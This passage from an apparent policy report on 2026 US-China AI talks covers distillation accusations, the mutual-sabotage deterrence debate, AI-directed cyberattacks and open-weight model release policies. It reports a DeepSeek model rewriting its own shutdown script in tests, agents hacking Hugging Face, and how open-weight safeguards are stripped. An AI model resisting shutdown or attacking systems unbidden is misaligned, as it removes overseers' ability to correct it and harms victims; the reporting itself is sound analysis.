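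On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the most detailed US government accusation so far. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' work. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but did not say in their summary that it had ordered them.

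Some details in the advisory cannot be right. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek drew on a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The agencies may have been thinking of later versions of R1 and V3, but the two American models also came out after the period the agencies gave. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot copied, although it is an open-weight model that Moonshot was free to use. Anthropic's traffic records still support the main accusation, but these mistakes make it easier for Beijing to dismiss.

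### China's answer

China's commerce ministry replied on 9 September that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also said that Washington wanted to keep a monopoly in computing power and data. The same day, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026). The Chinese embassy had already called the April memo's claims "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

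The Chinese replies deny the accusations but also defend the practice, and the defence is stronger than the denial. Chinese developers do release many open-weight models, and American companies benefit from them. But the ministry's statement, as Xinhua reported it, does not address the false accounts and hidden resellers, which are the most damaging part of the American case.

Chinese officials also accuse the United States of spying. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the NSA had been attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time, since 2022. The accusation was not about AI models, but Chinese officials can cite it when the NSA, one of the three agencies behind the September advisory, complains of Chinese conduct online.

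Anthropic's September report also claimed that Chinese labs had passed their own users' data to Claude to distil the model, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press. If that is true, an American company has received private information from China, which gives Beijing its own security reason to restrain the practice.

### Theft, breach of contract or normal practice

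The dispute is over Chinese companies distilling American models without permission. Nobody involved objects to distillation itself. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate method, and AI labs distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The three US agencies also consider it useful.

Copying a model's abilities from its answers is closer to breach of contract than to theft. The developer still has its model, and it sent the answers to a paying customer, although the customer may have lied about who they were. Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions forbid the copying it describes, and the false identity documents may also amount to fraud. But a contract claim is of little use against an anonymous reseller, and a company in China may be out of reach. Anthropic pointed out in its June letter that Alibaba has a New York stock listing and American operations,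 which would make it easier to penalise.

American developers have also been accused of using other people's work without permission. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's accusation alongside the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The settlement weakens the claim that only Chinese labs build on work they had no permission to use, though it does not excuse the fake accounts.

Distillation raises security concerns that are separate from the question of ownership and would remain even if a court found the practice legal. Anthropic says copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Just Security argues that the US government has its own interest in keeping copied abilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.

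### How much of China's progress it explains

American accusers disagree about how much distillation matters. The security agencies treat it as the core of Chinese development, while Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend on it "in significant part". Anthropic has an interest in the answer because it supports export controls, and critics cite Chinese progress as proof that the controls do not work. Anthropic argues that if the progress came from copying, the case for controls is stronger, because copying on this scale also takes advanced chips.

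The sharpest dispute is over Kimi K3. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, through large-scale distillation (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Anthropic restored global access to Fable on 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, according to the opinion article *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026). Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute said there was not enough time to copy one into the other. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute argued that if copying answers were enough, every lab would already be at the frontier. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that other researchers also saw no evidence for the claim and praised K3's technical innovations.

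The dates are less conclusive than they seem. Anthropic restored access to Fable on 1 July, which means some customers had used it earlier. Labs can also move fast. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic's September report also mentions one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model.

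Both sides sound plausible, perhaps because training happens in stages. A lab first trains a model on an enormous quantity of text, then refines it with a much smaller set of examples and exercises. Most of the techniques that the agencies say Moonshot copied belong to the second stage. Moonshot could not have built a model of K3's size from Fable's answers in two weeks. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and even a hundred billion tokens of copied answers would have been less than 1 per cent of that. But Moonshot could perhaps have used some of Fable's answers to improve a model that was nearly finished.

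Distillation has therefore probably made Chinese models better and cheaper without accounting for most of their developers' work. The refining stage strongly affects how well a model reasons and writes software, so even a small share of the training material can make a large difference. The firms using distillation have not caught up with the leading models, however. DeepSeek itself put its V4 model about three to six months behind the frontier, according to Lawfare. Asia Times credits Chinese firms with efficient designs that activate only part of a model for each question, which they could not have obtained just by collecting another model's answers.

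### Accusations before summits

The main American accusations came shortly before meetings between the two governments or just after news of planned talks. Kratsios issued his memo three weeks before Trump met Xi in Beijing. He accused Moonshot on 22 July, the day after Reuters reported that the two governments were planning AI talks. The September advisory appeared twelve days before the negotiators met in New York. Around the same time, Bessent, who was about to lead the American side, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

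At least some of this looks deliberate. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* counted the April memo among several moves by China hawks in the administration to undercut the case for better relations. The evidence about September is weaker. Khalid thought Washington was trying to use the accusation as leverage on trade, and warned that distillation was the agenda item most likely to spoil the meeting. An analysis from Fudan University had described the April memo as part of a new round of technology controls, which suggests Chinese negotiators might see any American proposal on distillation the same way.

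The talks survived, and they seem to have restrained Washington as well. Uren cites a June Reuters report that the Commerce Department was about to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on its trade blacklist. The administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. China's commerce ministry was careful too, offering constructive discussions in the same statement in which it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

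The complaint about distillation has affected the mood of the talks more than their results. The AI passages published after the September summit mention neither distillation nor chip controls, although these are the complaints that Washington and Beijing raise most often. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group said future meetings could take up distillation once the two sides had built some trust.

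### Why a pause can look like a gift

Copying also affects how American officials see any proposal to pause training. If American labs stopped while Chinese labs kept working, the Chinese labs could use distillation to move closer to the best American models at low cost, or catch up at once by stealing the weights. The United States would have given up part of its lead, and how much lead a country could safely give up in a slowdown would become a question of security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a safety slowdown in an essay on 12 September, but Lim and Kok note that he also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger".

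The argument works better for stolen weights and research secrets than for distillation. If the US agencies are right that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, an American pause would leave Chinese labs without new American models to copy, and they would approach the American level without passing it. If they could pass it on their own, distillation explains less of their progress than the agencies believe. An American official who says that China depends on copying therefore has less reason to fear that it would race ahead during a pause.

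### Secrecy and the case for stronger security

Developers who fear copying have reason to reveal less. Trump signed a directive in June ordering the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The September advisory recommends that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fake customers often used these accounts to gain access.

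Some of these measures will also affect honest outsiders. An independent researcher testing a model for dangerous abilities may send thousands of similar questions about one narrow skill, much like the pattern Anthropic looks for. If the company mistakes the researcher for someone copying the model, it may alter the answers without telling them, and the test results will be wrong. A foreign government that relies on outside tests to judge an American model would have the same problem. It would also have few other ways to check the model, since a lab that fears espionage is likely to treat foreign inspectors as possible spies.

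Stronger security at AI labs could make an agreement on guardrails easier to reach. A government that trusts its labs' defences can accept a pause with less fear that a rival will steal their models in the meantime. Guarding model weights is also one of the few steps in this competition that need not make the other side less safe, because it is defensive. Each country would benefit if criminals and terrorists could not steal the other's models, and each can improve its own defences without waiting for a treaty.

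Even perfect protection for the weights would not prevent distillation, because the copier uses the same service as everyone else. Tight security could also make it easier for a lab to hide a broken promise, and a rival might take it as a sign of a secret military project. But labs can protect their weights and training methods and still publish their safety rules and many of their test results, which would give a rival some idea of what they are doing without giving it the means to copy their work.

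## Sabotage: attacks on a rival's AI and attacks carried out with AI

Talks about AI often confuse two fears of sabotage. One is that a state may disable or corrupt a rival's AI projects. The other is that states or criminals using AI, or runaway AI systems, may attack power grids, banks and other infrastructure. In September 2026, American officials wanted to discuss attacks carried out with AI. Attacks on AI projects have so far interested strategists more than negotiators, and neither government's September text on AI mentions them.

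### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known argument about attacks on AI projects comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They expect great powers to sabotage any rival project that comes close to superintelligence, in the researchers' sense of the word rather than the US government's. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

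Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate and defend the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could invent weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might find a way to disarm their nuclear forces. Those rivals could not rely on its promise to use such power peacefully. A small lead could also grow quickly if a lab handed its research over entirely to AI systems, a step they call an intelligence recursion. What those systems built might be impossible to control, so even the state's allies would have reason for alarm.

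The argument also depends on AI projects being easy to damage. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe security at most labs as lax and the supply of the best chips as fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a lab in a race would rather spend on research.

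If these premises hold, a government that wants to race for superintelligence should expect its rivals to wreck the project, and may decide not to try. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, describes how the attacks could escalate from secret interference to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally hostilities unrelated to AI. Strategists call this sequence an escalation ladder. Each step gives the other government a chance to back down before the next.

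Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make this situation more predictable. Governments would tell each other in advance which projects they would attack and how. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also let rivals see enough of what happens inside a data centre to recognise one that only runs a chatbot. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that it looks like a drastic escalation.

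Leaving AI projects open to attack conflicts with the case for securing model weights. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security would have to be strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other's work. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, concludes that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want labs to reach RAND's fifth security level, which is supposed to keep out the most capable states. But if a foreign state can break into a lab to damage a model, it can also steal the weights. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if security became good enough to keep hackers out, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes.

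### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared to launch its nuclear weapons because the other could always strike back. But nuclear retaliation comes after an attack, while MAIM calls for sabotage before the rival has done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace lasted because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on a constant threat to strike first.

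Wildeford and Delaney make the most detailed comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence stable and find that AI clearly meets none of them.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear trigger for a response | A launch | None, because progress is gradual |
| Warning | Missiles are visible in time to react | A project may be hidden, or its abilities hard to judge |
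| Knowing who attacked | Clear | AI could imitate another country's methods |
| Surviving a first strike | Very likely | Unknown |
| A response that works | Very likely | Owners may rebuild data centres or move the training |
| Keeping control of the weapon | Missiles do not launch themselves | An AI system might escape control |
| Shared understanding of the rules | Strong | Weak so far |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need to pass all the same tests. Fear of sabotage can discourage a project even if nobody would know who the saboteur was, and a state that acts first does not need weapons that survive an attack. This reasonably answers two of the seven points, but a saboteur still has to know what the rival is building, decide when to act and do enough damage to matter.

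### Whether states can see each other's projects

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments would often misjudge a rival's progress. They can track its chips and data centres, but better training methods can matter as much and are far harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the company had achieved so much through efficient design.

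Arnold writes that American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. Washington would then attack needlessly. Or the spies might miss a powerful new type of model, and Washington would do nothing until it was too late. Fear of acting too late makes a needless attack more likely, especially if each government suspects that the other is about to strike.

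Watching a rival's labs can itself raise tensions. A spy who enters a lab's network to judge its progress can also copy the research, as Arnold notes, or prepare to damage it. The lab that discovers the intrusion may be unable to tell which of these the spy intended.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could start a conflict, but argue that any race for superintelligence carries this risk, with or without MAIM. They think inspections and regular contact would reduce the danger, and that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state would have to threaten an attack to get inspections, but without inspections it could not tell when the rival's actions justified an attack.

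### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks's main example of a red line, an act that would justify sabotage, is running thousands of AI systems to do fully automated AI research. Abecassis thinks waiting until then is dangerously late, because a lab at that stage may need little time to turn its lead into a decisive weapon. Labs also automate their research gradually, so a rival may be unable to tell when they have crossed the line. Even developers find it hard to predict what their next model will be able to do, and its abilities can keep growing after training.

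In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a vague threat can work. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response. The generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

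The comparison is only partly convincing, because a national blackout is obvious to everyone, while automated research happens inside a company and looks much like its ordinary work. Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which are easier to monitor. Drawing it there would also delay some of the benefits of AI.

### How long the damage would last

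Sabotage may do little more than slow a rival down. Abecassis notes that developers measure a model's performance throughout training and can go back to a saved copy if they detect interference. Physical damage is hard to spread widely enough. He estimates that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI, but both programmes continued at a slower pace.

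Missiles would not necessarily work better. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees a reason to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack.

Delaney suggests that the effects of sabotage could last longer. If China planted hidden malicious code in an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might be afraid to use the model for military work. Chinese officials similarly worry about backdoors in American chips. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that delay would be useful in any case, because a state under threat would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods.

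Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these guesses gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen. Adding ten points to each guess raises the result to 39 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15.

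### Escalation or resilience

An attack on a data centre could also start a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which by their account left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might therefore consider sabotage a greater risk than American superintelligence. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, one of the first critiques of MAIM, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

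Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the aggressor is the state that tries to dominate everyone else, and that sabotage to stop it is self-defence. That argument might justify an attack, but the country under attack would be unlikely to accept it, especially if it believed its project was peaceful.

Mazarr proposes almost the opposite policy, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI and would protect their own by spreading it out and keeping spare capacity. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for AI infrastructure that can withstand attack, without restricting the pace of American progress. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, expect a secret and heavily defended race to cause panic.

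The disagreement depends largely on how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge gradually and unevenly, so that no country gains an overwhelming advantage at any one moment. If he is right, attacking a rival's data centres would bring little benefit at huge risk. But if automated research could turn a lead of a few months into lasting dominance, a promise not to interfere would do little to reassure the weaker country. None of the AI agreements announced in 2026 includes such a promise.

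### AI-directed cyberattacks on the agenda

Attacks carried out with AI were on the American agenda from the start. When news of the planned talks broke in July, Asia Times (2026) reported that they would cover models that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that curbing AI-directed cyberattacks topped the American list for Xi's visit in September.

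*US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, cites an unnamed source who said Washington wanted the two countries to cooperate in monitoring such attacks. Washington also worried that a future Chinese model could match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. A White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for mid-September. But Bessent told Axios on 16 September that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" at the New York talks that weekend (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Scoop*).

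In an "AI-directed" attack, a person may use a model to help break into a network, or AI agents may break in without anyone having ordered an attack. The second kind happened in July, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models hacked the start-up Hugging Face. A promise by two governments not to attack each other would not prevent an accident like that.

The US government was also trying to protect its own networks. In a June executive order, President Trump told agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of military, national security and civilian government systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order also covers critical infrastructure, much of which private companies own.

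Beijing said much less about cyberattacks before the talks. China's foreign, science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator did not immediately answer questions from Reuters. Nikkei's sources said Beijing wanted to use the summit to reopen the issue of chip controls. In Washington, Xi proposed that the two countries work together against the misuse of AI. His proposal is broad enough to include cyberattacks, but it does not commit China to the monitoring the Americans wanted.

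### Asking the labs to police themselves

The Reuters report also describes an American proposal to ask AI labs in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. The proposal suited the US administration, which dislikes regulation and in the same week urged other G20 members to take a hands-off approach to AI.

Labs would be useful partners because the developer of a closed model may notice a customer preparing an attack before the victim does. If the developer warned other labs, that customer would find it harder to continue with another company's model. This would work less well for open-weight models, which people run on their own machines.

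Days after the Reuters report, US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation, and those companies would be among the obvious partners in any exchange. If an American lab explained how it had caught a group of hackers, a Chinese lab might learn how to hide its distillation accounts. Arnold notes that Chinese companies must assist their government when it asks, so a warning about a flaw could reach Chinese intelligence before anyone fixed the flaw. Chinese labs would have similar fears, since the White House has promised American AI companies closer coordination with the government.

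A lab is also unlikely to report a customer that works for its own country's intelligence services, so self-policing would mostly catch criminals. Labs could fairly safely share some information about them, such as the details of a fraud or of a flaw that engineers have already fixed. That would still be useful, though it falls well short of the monitoring Washington had in mind. Labs could also start before their governments sign an agreement.

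### Why criminals make defence a shared interest

Criminals can attack banks and hospitals in both the United States and China, and much of the software they exploit is the same. Repairing a widely used open-source program protects users in both countries. This helps explain why the former American officials in Kimmel's survey considered such repairs one of the few promising topics for talks.

Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), by Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, draws on seven years of a track II dialogue on AI and national security, and describes cyberattacks that use AI as a concern the two countries share. Experts interviewed by Lim and Kok also thought the countries could cooperate on weaknesses they share, despite mistrusting each other. Mazarr expects few of the deliberate misuses of AI to come from great powers, and thinks a growing number of separate threats from individuals and groups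 is the more serious danger.

Criminals could also cause a crisis between the two governments. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate the coding style and habits of another country's hackers. If a gang shut down an American port and the attack looked Chinese, Washington might wrongly retaliate against China. Beijing would then have a strong reason to help find the culprits, but Washington would have just as much reason to distrust its help.

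### What each state's own hacking rules out

Both governments also break into foreign networks. US officials believe Chinese hackers known as Volt Typhoon have entered American power and water systems so that China could disrupt them and distract the public if it invaded Taiwan. China denies responsibility. Trump said after the May summit that he and Xi had discussed cyberattacks and spying. When reporters asked about the intrusions, he replied "you don't know that", but said they were "very possible". Nextgov's *Trump says he and Xi discussed cyberattacks and spying between US, China* (2026) called his remarks a rare public acknowledgement of American efforts to monitor Chinese networks and officials.

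These operations depend on the same kind of flaws that defenders want to repair. If an American agency knows of a weakness in software that Chinese ministries use, reporting it would protect American users, but the agency might lose its access. Chinese agencies face the same choice, and models like Mythos will make that choice far more common.

Neither government is therefore likely to promise to stop using AI for hacking. Each would find it hard to check whether the other had kept the promise, and would lose intelligence it considers essential. A promise not to disrupt civilian power or water supplies in peacetime would require them to give up less, because spying could continue. But it would still let hackers enter those systems and wait, which is what US officials accuse Volt Typhoon of doing.

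A broader ban would also affect MAIM. Cyberattacks are among the mildest forms of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, and data centres depend on the same electricity grids as homes and hospitals. If the two countries kept a promise not to attack each other's grids and networks, a government determined to stop a rival's AI project would have fewer options short of missiles.

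## Open-weight models in the talks

Even if two governments promised not to attack each other's networks, a criminal could download a capable AI model and use it to hack a bank. Most of the strongest models available for download come from China. Bessent said before the New York talks that they would cover "both open and closed weight models", but the AI passages published after the Washington summit mention neither kind.

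### Why open weights are hard to limit

A developer that discovers a danger in a closed model can retrain it or tighten its filters. Neither step affects open weights that people have already downloaded. Nobody can recall those weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so it would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Users can run it on machines with no internet connection, where nobody can monitor them.

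Safeguards are also easy to lose. Some are separate programs that check questions and answers on the developer's servers, so anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without them. Others are refusals that the model learned in training, which further training can remove. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, recently tested a DeepSeek model with and without its provider's guardrails. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the guardrails and 12 per cent of the time with them.

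A foreign state can study an open-weight model and adapt it for military use without stealing anything. Chinese labs have benefited from American open-weight models. According to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, many of them first built on Meta's Llama.

Hardware still limits what people can do with the weights. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. Most criminals would have to rent that equipment from companies that could check their customers, but a hostile state would not have to rent.

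The danger from open-weight models is real but still limited. In July the British and American government testing bodies, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no active defenders, so the result suggests a threat to small, poorly protected organisations more than to a national power grid.

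### What openness offers

Outside researchers can study an open-weight model without the developer's permission. They can send it thousands of suspicious questions without losing their accounts, which is useful now that American companies watch for distillation. But the weights do not reveal everything about a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the information about training data that the usual definition of open source requires. Without that information, a deliberately planted flaw might go unnoticed.

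Open models are also cheap, partly because any company with enough hardware can offer them. Mozilla, which has long promoted open software, reported in September that the best open model scored three points below the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60 per cent as much.

Users who have downloaded a model's weights can also keep running that version if a foreign supplier cuts them off. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict access to their models in China. Any government that relies on a closed American model has to consider that it might lose access too.

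Openness can help defenders as well. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September how his company responded when agents built on OpenAI models attacked it. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Delangue's team first tried closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Hugging Face distributes open models, so Delangue had a business reason to tell this story. It still shows a problem with safeguards, which may not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

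### How far open models are behind

The case for restricting open weights depends partly on how soon open models match the abilities of closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives two estimates by the UK AI Security Institute. Mozilla cites the research group Epoch AI and makes its own estimate from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

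| Date | Measurement | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 6 to 10 months | The Decoder |
| By July 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | The Decoder |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI's average | About 4 months | Mozilla |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| 3 December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
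| 3 December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |

These measurements use different tests, so the table does not show a precise trend. They suggest that open-weight models will probably match today's best closed models within about half a year. The gap may be wider for particular skills, and the figures leave out any unreleased models that are stronger. On Raschka's measure, the Chinese model is almost three months ahead of Amazon's.

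The British institute warned against taking comfort from the gap of a few months between closed and open models, because open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". But those months can be valuable if defenders use the closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything similar.

### China's open-model diplomacy

The Chinese government presents open models as something China shares with the world. Two days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted the model on the city's English-language website. The day before, Xi had told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 nations, mainly in the Global South.

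For a poorer country, a free model it can adapt to its own language may be worth more than promised access to a better American one. Roytburg quotes Pakistan, which has joined a new Chinese-led AI organisation, as warning that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". If Washington proposed banning open frontier models, many governments would see it as an attempt to make them buy American models.

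Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to release open-weight models. Webster argues that open releases bring start-ups attention, investment and talent, and could bring customers to China's cloud companies. American chip controls make openness more attractive, because a lab short of chips struggles to serve its users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can do some of the serving. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, has said that the real winners in AI will be the firms that use it in factories and elsewhere. If he is right, China would lose less by giving models away.

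China's support for openness has limits, however. Webster notes that Xi's next point in the same speech was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and that Chinese leaders have long insisted on both development and security. He thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

### The American interest in open models

The leading American labs sell access to closed models. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write that open models could be disastrous for the labs' profit margins if they remain good enough at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore benefit commercially from limits on open weights. Their safety arguments for such limits may still be right, but Chinese officials have an obvious reason to distrust them.

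On 15 September, the US treasury secretary told Congress that developing more open models was part of how the country should compete with China (Revell 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). American companies already use Chinese models, so a shortage of good American alternatives gives Chinese developers influence even in the United States.

The next day, Bessent told Curi and Caputo that the talks would cover open models as well as closed ones. He also mentioned "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems", meaning a split into separate American and Chinese technologies. He may have wanted safety standards for Chinese open models, or a market in which American ones could compete. Only two months earlier, he had threatened to sanction Chinese model makers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese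 AI model makers* (2026).

More American open models would also make it harder to keep American AI capabilities from China. Chinese labs could download those models and would no longer need false accounts to learn from them. Washington would have to decide whether keeping its technology from China matters more than having the rest of the world use it.

### Restrictions on security grounds

Neither government appears to have banned the open release of powerful models, though both have considered restrictions. According to Mozilla's September report, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it" over the previous few weeks, while a major American lab returned to open weights.

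Officials in Beijing met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They wanted to protect national security and keep control of leading technology, and American models such as Mythos had added to their concern. Analysts quoted around the same time in Shen's *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) thought regulation might soon change. Xi praised openness nine days after the Straits Times report, and Moonshot went ahead with K3.

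Webster infers that officials did not consider K3 or the other recent open releases an unacceptable risk, since officials could have stopped those releases. He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests would be more likely to do so.

If Beijing stopped releasing the weights of its best models, Washington might not be pleased. Fewer criminals would have those weights, but American testers would lose their best way to examine Chinese AI. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether China had adopted the limit for safety or to keep its technology from foreigners.

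Chinese companies have moved faster than their government. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval for offering a model online and for releasing its weights. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report in the Chinese business press, describes how DeepSeek will test every candidate for open release without the safeguards on its servers. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek will place the model at one of three levels:

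- L1: the model is weaker than the best open-weight model already available. DeepSeek may release it after the usual safety assessment.
- L2: the model matches or beats the best open-weight model but is behind the closed frontier. It needs further analysis, strict safeguards and the approval of the company's ethics committee.
- L3: the model matches or beats the closed frontier. DeepSeek will keep the weights closed unless it can document a sufficient safety margin.

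The policy is stricter than a general promise to be careful, but DeepSeek decides whether the margin is sufficient, and most of its committee members come from inside the company. The levels also move, so DeepSeek can release more under L1 whenever any lab releases a stronger open model.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot had already applied a similar idea. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3, through its own services on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. During development, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting much better at hacking. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later exercises. Moonshot removed both from the version it released but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

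Moonshot then compared that version with one trained without the cuts. Its in-house test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. The version without the cuts succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version on 81 per cent. K3, which Moonshot had launched three months earlier, had scored 33.3 per cent.

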